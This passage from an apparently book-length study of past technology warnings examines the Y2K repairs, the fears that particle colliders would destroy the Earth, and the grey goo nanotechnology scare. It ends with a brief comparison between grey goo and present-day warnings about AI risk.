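Quiggin also argues that officials could have foreseen this. Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as accounts and forecasts began to reach into the next year, and the other 65 per cent later. There should therefore have been about twice as many failures after 1999 as during it. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, this implied that none would fail later. The argument is stronger for the many organisations that had not repaired their systems, because repairs may explain why the others had a quiet 1999.

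The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary and offered several explanations for the small number of failures abroad. Foreign countries had been better prepared than they looked, partly because multinational companies had repaired their local systems. Countries that started late had learned from those that started early and worked fast in the last two months of 1999. Many had put extra staff on duty, switched to manual operation or set their clocks back. Some were also less computerised than the United States.

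Quiggin finds the last explanation plausible for very poor countries but absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. On the standard account, countries with older machines and programs should have suffered more. He also doubts that latecomers could have copied other people's work if, as governments had insisted, organisations needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. He asks why, if copying was possible, Australia did not do it too.

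When a software company repaired a widely used program, customers in Italy benefited as much as customers in Australia. A single country could save money by waiting for these repairs, but if every country had waited, the repairs might not have been made. The comparison between countries therefore understates the value of repairing shared software. It is still strong evidence against spending large sums on checking equipment that others had found harmless.

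Anderson published his survey of Cambridge University three weeks before the year 2000 began, so hindsight could not have shaped it, and he had earlier warned about the problem himself. The university had more than 150 departments, colleges and institutes, with equipment ranging from office computers to particle accelerators. Staff found faults in many systems, but none that would have had a serious impact if left until January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. But Anderson did not count some systems, including expensive scanners, that would have failed without patches from their manufacturers. The university could safely have done very little partly because its suppliers had already fixed these systems.

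The Senate committee and Quiggin each had a position to defend, since the committee had spent two years urging people to act and Quiggin had publicly predicted that little would happen. Quiggin exempts a few critical systems from "fix on failure", so they disagree mainly about the rest. Even Italy repaired its critical systems, so the international comparison cannot show what would have happened if banks or benefit offices had done nothing. For less critical systems, Quiggin has the better case, except for systems like Sheffield's, where "fix on failure" does not work because nobody notices the failure.

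### Judging a harm that did not happen

When people act on a warning, they remove much of the evidence that it was right. Quiggin points out that this also distorts decisions beforehand, because a manager who repairs too much can always claim success, while one who repairs too little may face blame or a lawsuit.

Some outcomes are still informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone thinks there is an even chance that the danger was real. In a country that repaired everything, a quiet New Year is likely either way, say 95 per cent if the danger was real and 99 per cent if it was not, so the quiet lowers the chance that it was real only from 50 to 49 per cent. In a country that repaired nothing, a quiet New Year might have a probability of 20 per cent if the danger was real and still 99 per cent if it was not, so the quiet lowers the chance to 17 per cent. Italy's quiet New Year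 is therefore stronger evidence against the danger than America's, though weaker than it would have been if Italians had done nothing and borrowed nothing.

Users of the same product offer a closer comparison. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to one payment program charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. Cases like these show that the fault was real and that the repair worked, and they give some idea of the harm without it.

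Tests made before the repairs are also useful evidence, because the repairs could not have affected the results. Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb* reports that a consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 per cent could mishandle dates, though some made only occasional mistakes. Fears of collapse relied heavily on embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery such as lifts and power stations, which would be very hard to replace. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. The New York Review of Books explained at the time that most such chips count hours of use or do not track the date.

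Harm that begins before anyone acts is another kind of evidence. Ozone loss had already begun before the Montreal Protocol, so the claim that the treaty averted a larger loss is stronger than any similar claim about Y2K. Governments could also have created the missing evidence by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and recording what happened, but none seems to have tried. Quiggin notes that Australia accounted for its whole programme in a 17-page report and, in *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, finds almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the costs and benefits.

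The evidence is good enough to judge the second warning. North expected society to collapse despite the repairs, and it did not. The claim that society would have collapsed without the repairs is harder to test, but the results for embedded chips and the lack of serious disruption in badly prepared countries are both strong evidence against it.

| Entry | The year 2000 problem |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Of system failures: Bemer in the 1970s and de Jager from 1993, both with training and experience in computing, against the indifference of managers. Of social collapse: North and other popular writers, many without such training |
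| Who opposed | Managers who did not want to pay, until the mid-1990s. Later a few sceptics such as Quiggin, while most governments endorsed the first warning |
| Who stood to gain or lose | Consultants, programmers and equipment sellers gained from repairs. Organisations bore the cost, and their managers risked blame if systems failed |
| Mechanism claimed | Programs read 00 as 1900 and stop or give wrong results. In the second warning, these failures spread from one system to the next until essential services break down |
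| Evidence at the time | The fault was certain and easy to demonstrate. How much harm it would do was largely guesswork until the tests of 1999 |
| Prediction | Widespread failures around 1 January 2000 unless people repaired the systems. In the second warning, the breakdown of society |
| Response | Repairs costing perhaps $300–500 billion worldwide, mostly between 1995 and 1999 |
| Outcome: system failures | Averted, mainly in critical systems and shared software. Much of the other spending was probably unnecessary |
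| Outcome: social collapse | False alarm |

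## Particle colliders and the destruction of the Earth

In July 1999, *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, which was about to collide gold nuclei at almost the speed of light. Wagner wondered whether a collision might make a tiny black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet "within minutes". He had calculated that the collider was too weak for this, but he wrote that his calculations might be wrong and asked whether it was "for certain" below the threshold. *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (1999), a mailing-list post, reproduces his letter and the reply.

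Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote the reply. He said the black hole scenario was not credible, but added that the collider might produce strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He wrote that people might worry about strangelets converting ordinary matter into more strangelets, though he found that implausible too. Johnson notes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek started a new fear while trying to calm another. On 18 July the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang Machine could destroy the Earth". The laboratory's director, John Marburger, answered it the next day in *Statement by John Marburger, Brookhaven Lab Director, On Consequences of RHIC Operations* (1999). He also had four physicists, including Wilczek, review the dangers.

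Wilczek later remembered Wagner as "a banana farmer in Hawaii", according to Discover's *World Science Festival*. *Breathe easy, the LHC still won't swallow the Earth* (Dacey, 2010) describes him as a high-school physics teacher, and *Disaster caused by Heavy Ion Collisions at RHIC?*, a seminar text from Frankfurt, describes him as a physicist who had moved into botany. The last two descriptions suggest some training in physics, but none of the three accounts mentions a research post, and almost no particle physicist shared his view.

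### Three scenarios

The first scenario is Wagner's black hole. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the Brookhaven review by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, calculated that even on generous assumptions, gravity between particles would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of 10²² (1 followed by 22 zeros).

The second scenario is vacuum decay. Physicists think that empty space has a structure and could exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or ice. If our state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower-energy state. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

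Most of the review was about strangelets, which are hypothetical small lumps of matter containing three kinds of quark. Ordinary atomic nuclei consist of only two kinds, up and down. The third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays almost at once. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter containing all three kinds might nevertheless be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A disaster would be possible only if he was right, strangelets could last, a collision could make one, and that strangelet had a negative electric charge.

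A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A negative strangelet would attract and absorb a nucleus, becoming positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, estimated that an Earth fully converted to strange matter would be a ball about 100 metres in radius.

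Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. Searches had found no strange matter. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so a lump of strange matter should contain fewer of them, which would give it a positive charge. Making a lump in a hot collision would be like "producing an ice cube in a furnace". One model predicted one negatively charged strangelet of a plausible size in about 10⁴⁶ collisions, and the collider was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

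### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists did not want to rely on theory alone, since the purpose of the experiment was to learn something new. Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, have been colliding with other nuclei for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider reaches. For vacuum decay, the argument goes as follows:

1. The collider will produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions.
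2. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us.
3. None of them destroyed our vacuum, because we are here.
4. The chance of disaster per collision is therefore unlikely to be much above 1 in 10⁴⁷, and the collider's total risk is at most about 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting gold collisions gives a weaker bound, 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still negligible. The argument depends on a long natural record of the same event, which advanced AI does not have. Stanley Cohen made a looser version of this argument when he pointed out that genes may also cross between species in nature.

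To assess the risk from strangelets, the reviewers looked at the Moon, which has iron in its rocks and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Cosmic-ray iron has struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times in five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter.

But the comparison is imperfect. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet they form moves very fast and would probably break apart against the next nuclei in its path. In a collider, two equal beams meet head-on, so a strangelet may be left almost at rest, intact and surrounded by matter. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that only about one lunar strangelet in a million would survive. The strength of the remaining bound depended on how closely the lunar collisions had to match those at Brookhaven.

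| Lunar collisions counted | Upper bound on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Gold on iron, at the same energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at the new collider's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the new collider's energy | 1, which is no bound at all |

The reviewers trusted the first row most, because they expected strangelets to form more easily at lower energies. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, three physicists associated with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tried to avoid the problem of speed in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999). They considered cosmic rays that hit each other in space and leave slow products, which new stars would sweep up. Any strangelet among these products would blow up its star, so the observed rate of stellar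 explosions limits how often this happens. The physicists put the risk at no more than 2 in 100 million over the collider's life.

That argument has a gap too. A strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second might have time to start growing at Brookhaven, but in space it would decay long before a star formed. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that a determined pessimist could find assumptions that defeat every bound based on observation alone. But such assumptions do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely, and the group rested its case on the theory.

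### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

In their review, Jaffe and colleagues called gravity strong enough to make black holes in an accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. By 2001 physicists were publishing papers on how CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), might produce such black holes. The papers drew on theories in which space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, that would make gravity far stronger at short range. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) uses this as an example of a safety argument whose assumptions later theory undermined.

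The new papers assumed that such black holes would vanish almost instantly. In 1974 Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes radiate energy, and one this small should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody had observed this radiation, and critics asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered in layers, each of which assumes that the one before has failed:

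- **Black holes decay.** Several separate derivations agree with Hawking's. More generally, quantum theory allows a heavy object to break up unless some conservation law prevents it, and no such law protects a black hole that ordinary particles have made.
- **If they do not decay, they should stay charged.** Quarks carry charge, so the black holes they form usually would too. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects. Charged ones lose energy as they pass through matter, so they would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both still exist.
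- **If they are stable and neutral, they grow slowly or would have destroyed stars.** A neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would cross the whole Earth with about one collision on the way, so here the Earth's survival shows nothing. A few from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

Most of the analysis is in the third layer. The black hole would start out far smaller than a proton and grow only by absorbing particles that came very close. How fast it grew would depend on the distance beyond which the extra dimensions no longer strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would take longer to grow than the Sun has left to shine. If it is more, the black hole might consume the Earth in tens of thousands of years or less.

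For the dangerous cases, Giddings and Mangano looked at white dwarfs, dead stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth. A white dwarf is dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then consume it thousands of times faster than it would consume the Earth. They listed eight heavy white dwarfs with magnetic fields too weak to have deflected the cosmic rays, and half of these stars were at least a billion years old. Their existence rules out every case in which the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap, so no case remains. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide a further check that depends more on what cosmic rays consist of.

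*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) later extended this kind of analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

### Critics of the reasoning

Some physicists agreed that the colliders were almost certainly safe but thought their colleagues had argued badly. Francesco Calogero of the University of Rome wrote that the reviews seemed biased towards allaying fears and that Brookhaven had commissioned its review "a bit late in the game". He proposed that a red team try to prove the experiment dangerous while a blue team assessed it objectively, and that the two then debate. He also warned against multiplying the small probabilities of the separate conditions for a strangelet disaster, because one misunderstanding about how hundreds of quarks behave together could make several of the estimates wrong at once.

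Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined what the bounds meant in expected deaths. With the six billion people then alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and the 1 in 100,000 bound from the Moon comes to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also found plain mistakes. The CERN group had written that its bound made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. The bound was 2 in 100 million for the planned ten years. Over 500 million years, which is 50 million times as long, it rises to 1, so it does not rule out the Earth's destruction in that period. In the first version of the Brookhaven paper, the reviewers said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent objected, but in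 April 2003 the laboratory's website was still directing readers to the old version.

Kent noted that these figures were upper limits, and that the true risk would be zero if current theory was right. Alvaro de Rújula of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. That objection is fair if someone presents 120 deaths as a forecast, but it doesn't answer Kent, who was asking whether the bound by itself was good enough to reassure the public, as the physicists had claimed.

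No one had agreed beforehand on how small a risk would be acceptable. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million. Kent could find no calculation behind the figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made it up. Kent worked from British rules on radioactive waste and concluded that a consistent limit on the risk of killing everyone would be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year.

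### The court cases

*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) reports that before the LHC started in September 2008, people telephoned CERN in tears, begging it not to switch the machine on. Wagner and a co-plaintiff had sued in a federal court in Honolulu in March 2008. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had too small a part in the project for its environmental law to apply, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. The European Court of Human Rights also refused an emergency request to halt the start-up. None of these courts had to decide whether the safety argument was correct.

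Johnson, an American law professor, thinks courts should be ready to intervene. A judge deciding whether to halt a project usually considers how large the harm would be and how likely it is, but this gives little guidance when the alleged harm is the end of the world. Most of the people who can assess that risk also belong to the profession that wants the experiment.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

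Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt such a number as it stands. It is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes. The full probability has two parts:

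P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is flawed.

- If the argument is sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion ≈ 1 in a billion
- If it is flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 10 million

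The total is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the calculation to lower the reported figure to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total. The ozone committees had the same problem when they estimated the uncertainty in known reactions but left out the reaction that caused the ozone hole.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinised as closely as papers in leading journals. The CERN group's strangelet argument had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing an error.

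The safety case for Brookhaven contained a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived, however common such disasters are. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets form. If disasters were frequent, it would be surprising to find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Their new estimate put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

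Ord and colleagues concluded that CERN's safety report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety. As an illustration, they supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the report's argument was flawed, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. They thought it bold to assume so low a risk without an argument for it.

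### Replies

Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at 1 in a billion can raise the estimate much more than lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. The objection that doubt could as easily lower a risk as raise it holds for a risk of 50 per cent.

Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed told the *New York Times* that quantum physics gives almost any event some probability, and that the LHC "might make dragons that might eat us up" (quoted in jdrouin 2008, *Apocalypse by Particle Accelerator*). Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world, but nobody has any reason to think it more dangerous than holding on to the pencil, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is less convincing for strangelets, because physicists had described a mechanism for disaster.

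The formula can also be applied to doubts about the paper that proposed it. If there is a 90 per cent chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and a report's estimate of 1 in a billion should stand, and a 10 per cent chance that the right figure is 1 in a million, the average risk is still about 1 in 10 million.

The most serious difficulty is estimating the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. The total estimated risk depends heavily on this figure, and nobody knows how to measure it. Setting it at 1 in 10,000 raises the total a hundredfold, while 1 in a billion hardly changes it. A flaw in a safety argument does not make the collider dangerous, and a mistake about white dwarfs would not affect the separate argument from Hawking radiation. The history of these arguments supports a low figure. Wilczek's reason for excluding black holes rested on assumptions that were later abandoned,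 and Tegmark and Bostrom found an error in another argument, but in both cases other reasons for thinking the collider safe remained.

Ord and colleagues accept that independent arguments help, and they praise Giddings and Mangano's layers for that reason. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a billion. The real chance is higher because, as Calogero warned, arguments can share mistakes. But the layers rest on fairly separate knowledge, since Hawking's result concerns quantum effects at the edge of a black hole and the last layer mostly uses the ordinary physics of dense matter.

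Brookhaven's collider began running in 2000 and the LHC in 2008. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that they were safe, because even someone who put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would have expected it to survive. Stronger evidence is that LHC experiments have looked for microscopic black holes and found none, and that physicists, including hostile ones, have checked the safety arguments and found no flaw that would make a disaster plausible.

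| Entry | Particle colliders |
|---|---|
| Who warned | Wagner in 1999 and again in 2008, with some training in physics but no research post, against the view of nearly all particle physicists |
| Who opposed | Wilczek, the Brookhaven and CERN reviewers, and Giddings and Mangano. Calogero and Kent accepted that disaster was very unlikely but criticised the reasoning |
| Who stood to gain or lose | The laboratories had machines worth hundreds of millions to billions at stake, and most reviewers worked in the field. Wagner gained publicity |
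| Mechanism claimed | A collision makes a black hole or a negative strangelet that absorbs the Earth, or tips empty space into a lower state |
| Evidence at the time | No evidence that any of the dangerous objects existed. Strong theory and cosmic-ray data against them, with gaps in the data for strangelets and neutral black holes |
| Prediction | Possible destruction of the Earth, with no probability. Wagner's own calculation in 1999 put the collider below the threshold |
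| Response | Safety reviews in 1999 and 2008, failed lawsuits, and no delay to either machine on safety grounds |
| Outcome | False alarm. The critics of the reasoning were right that the first reassurances claimed too much |

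## Self-replicating nanomachines

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines that might turn living things into more machines, much as strangelets in the collider scare were supposed to turn whatever they touched into more strangelets. His book *Engines of Creation* was mostly a hopeful account of nanotechnology, by which he meant building objects molecule by molecule. He expected it to bring cheap goods, cures for most diseases and the settlement of space, but one chapter, "Engines of Destruction", covered its dangers.

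The central device was the assembler, a machine smaller than a living cell, with an arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors would bring molecules to the arm, which would press them into place so that they bonded. A tape of coded molecules would supply the instructions. With the right tape, an assembler could build another assembler and copy the tape.

If such a machine could feed on materials found in nature, it might multiply outside the laboratory. Drexler wrote that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

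### The arithmetic of doubling

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's calculation of how fast a replicator could copy itself, which made the danger seem so large. Drexler assumed a replicator would have a billion atoms, more than six times as many as he thought it would need. If it placed a million atoms a second, about the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as some bacteria take.

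One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But each copy would also make copies, so the number would double every 1,000 seconds:

number of replicators = 2^(seconds ÷ 1,000)

After ten hours there would be 2³⁶ nanomachines, or more than 68 billion. If they were mostly carbon, they would together weigh about a milligram. Eight hours later they would weigh a ton, and about 20 hours after that, as much as the Earth.

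Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before then. Bacteria would also outweigh the Earth within days if they kept doubling, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The arithmetic shows how little time people might have to react, but the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the machines could consume materials that bacteria cannot and survive what kills bacteria.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas estimated how quickly replicators could consume the environment, which he called ecophagy. They would give off heat as they converted living matter. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would produce more heat and be easier to detect. By his estimates, Drexler's "matter of days" was far too short, but his reassurance assumed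 that somebody was watching for replicators and had a defence ready.

### Joy's essay and the calls for control

Few people outside nanotechnology had heard of grey goo before April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because the products of all three might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared that small groups could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without rare materials like uranium.

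Physicists had earlier persuaded Joy that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon. In 1999 one of them told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of a circuit, had become practical. Joy concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". This inference was weak, because a molecule that switches a current cannot build anything.

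Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy thought the shield might attack the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as military laboratories, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would swear to report violations.

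His model was how governments had given up biological weapons. But the 1972 treaty banning those weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that autumn in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, drafted its own guidelines, modelled partly on the recombinant DNA rules. Under these guidelines, no artificial replicator should be able to multiply in a natural environment. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American advocacy group that expected the technology within about a decade, wanted a single international programme to develop it and restrict its use. The group's research director, Chris Phoenix, warned that "panicked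 last-minute policy will be bad policy" (KurzweilAI, *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate*, 2003).

### Could anyone build an assembler?

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, and was a leading advocate of the US government's nanotechnology programme. In September 2001 he asked in *Scientific American* how soon people would see Drexler's machines, and answered "never". Drexler cites this answer in an open letter.

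Smalley argued that an assembler would need to control every atom in a reaction, with a separate "finger" for each. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit in the reaction space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and stay attached.

Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduces four letters in which the two men debated whether such machines could work. Smalley had objected that an assembler would need fingers to handle individual atoms, and Drexler replied that he had never proposed them. He said his machines would bring together reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours, and pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, need no fingers either.

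Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but said that they do it only in water, where nothing can make steel or a crystal of silicon. He argued that Drexler's machines would either have the limits of living things or depend on a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler chose the second option. His factories would use mechanical positioners instead of enzymes, holding the molecules so that only the intended parts could meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that very few reactions would be reliable enough for this method.

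Smalley's argument about fingers did not refute Drexler's proposal, and living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself. Smalley's point about the list of reactions was better, because Drexler had calculations but no working set of reactions. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, wrote in 2004 that no one had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Even if that was true, it is weak evidence that the technology would work, since few people had tried to build any part of it. In 2006 a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions such systems could carry out, their speed or their error rates, and it recommended experiments.

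Drexler called his method "exploratory engineering", meaning working out what known physical law allows. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Drexler comparing it with the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed on paper that rockets could reach space. But rockets had already existed for centuries when Tsiolkovsky made his calculations. Such a calculation may show that a machine would break no law of physics, but it cannot show that anyone will find a way to build it, or when.

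Both men had interests in the outcome. The Foresight Institute, which was not neutral, attributes Smalley's attack to fear for government funding. Baum, who was not a party to the dispute, also reports that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support. In his last letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler used the danger to argue for more research, and said that a country that failed to develop the technology would in effect be disarming itself.

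### The 2004 revision

In Britain, the Prince of Wales raised concerns about nanotechnology in 2003, and newspapers ran headlines about grey goo, a phrase that TechCentral.ie says he never used. The government asked the Royal Society (the national academy of sciences) and the Royal Academy of Engineering for a report. Many participants at a workshop the two bodies held for the study thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003).

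The final report, in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. It raised more concern about nanoparticles, tiny grains that factories were already making and people might inhale. It recommended that regulators treat them as new substances and that companies avoid releasing them until more was known.

Drexler had revised his own warning a month earlier, in a paper with Phoenix. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), said that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines. Drexler and Phoenix described a desktop factory in which tiny fixed machines would join molecules into small blocks and larger machines would join the blocks into products. A factory could make another factory, so output could still double repeatedly. But the tiny machines could not move about or use natural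 materials, so they could not escape and multiply.

In 1986 Drexler expected useful assemblers to be replicators, so an accident with a useful machine might have caused a disaster. In 2004 he argued that useful machines did not have to be replicators. Somebody could still build a free-living replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult and there would be little reason to do it. He and Phoenix wanted a ban on such devices and thought weapons made in the factories were the greater danger.

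The change came from a better design that Drexler had on paper, not from an experiment. Much of that design was already in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). The reassurance was therefore based on theoretical work, as the warning had been.

### A technology that never arrived

Joy's 20 years ended in 2020 without an assembler. In 1989 IBM researchers arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's initials, and chemists have since made molecules that perform simple mechanical steps, but nobody has built a machine that can assemble products in general, let alone copies of itself. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, call the field early-stage and complain that older, speculative papers dominate its literature.

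No one has shown that the machines are impossible, either. In *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when it might come, and was highly uncertain whether anyone could make grey goo even deliberately. Adam Marblestone, a scientist whom Open Philanthropy (2014) had consulted, thought molecular manufacturing was compatible in principle with the known laws of physics.

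The risk of grey goo is a product of several probabilities:

P(disaster) = P(someone builds a free-living replicator) × P(it escapes, if built) × P(nobody can stop it, if it escapes)

The record since 1986 shows that Joy expected self-replicating nanomachines too soon, and it makes them less likely to arrive soon now. It provides no evidence about what a replicator would do if it escaped.

Most of the false alarms in the earlier cases were settled by direct observation. Rowe and Martin put tumour-virus DNA into bacteria, fed the bacteria to mice and found no infection. The famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen by the date he gave. Drexler's claim was conditional, and its condition has not been met, so it remains unresolved in the sense used here.

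Governments did not adopt relinquishment, and difficulty and lack of money are enough to explain why assemblers do not exist. It would therefore be generous to credit the warning with averting the danger. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, from a careers charity that worries about AI, cites the low investment as a reason to treat the problem as less urgent. Drexler blamed slow progress in the United States on the belief that his machines were impossible, but other countries have not built them either.

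Other warnings also concern technologies that have not been built or widely used. Airlines never flew the large supersonic fleets that Harold Johnston feared would damage the ozone layer, and nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Johnston's warning was less speculative than Drexler's because chemists could measure the relevant reactions without any aircraft, while the main unknown in Drexler's case was whether the machine could exist.

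Warnings like the one about grey goo are hard to classify when estimating how often warnings prove right. Counting them as false alarms treats an untested warning as a wrong one. But leaving them out excludes the cases in which people worried about something nobody could make, and someone deciding in 2000 how much to worry would have wanted to know how common those cases were.

### The comparison with AI

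A column on TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, groups fears of AI with those of grey goo and "frankenfoods", and predicts that in 30 years someone will be writing about the "Great AI Panic of the 2020s". The columnist thinks that the scarier a name is, the less anyone checks the maths behind it. In the case of grey goo, people did plenty of maths but had no experiments.

Grey goo is arguably the closest precedent for AI risk. In both cases, people argued from theory about machines that did not yet exist, and much of the danger came from the machines' ability to copy themselves. Some people also worried about both technologies. Drexler wrote in 1986 that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth, Joy's essay covered robots as well as nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, took both dangers seriously. Advocates in both fields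 called for global control of a technology that they expected within a decade or two.

Unlike assemblers, AI systems already exist, so researchers can run experiments on them and watch how they behave. Neither Drexler's critics nor his supporters could do this with his machines. The TechCentral.ie columnist also concedes that the loudest warnings about AI now come from the people who built it. These are strong reasons to treat the two cases differently, but they do not fully support the AI warning, which concerns systems that could overpower humanity. The existence of weaker systems does not prove that those will follow.

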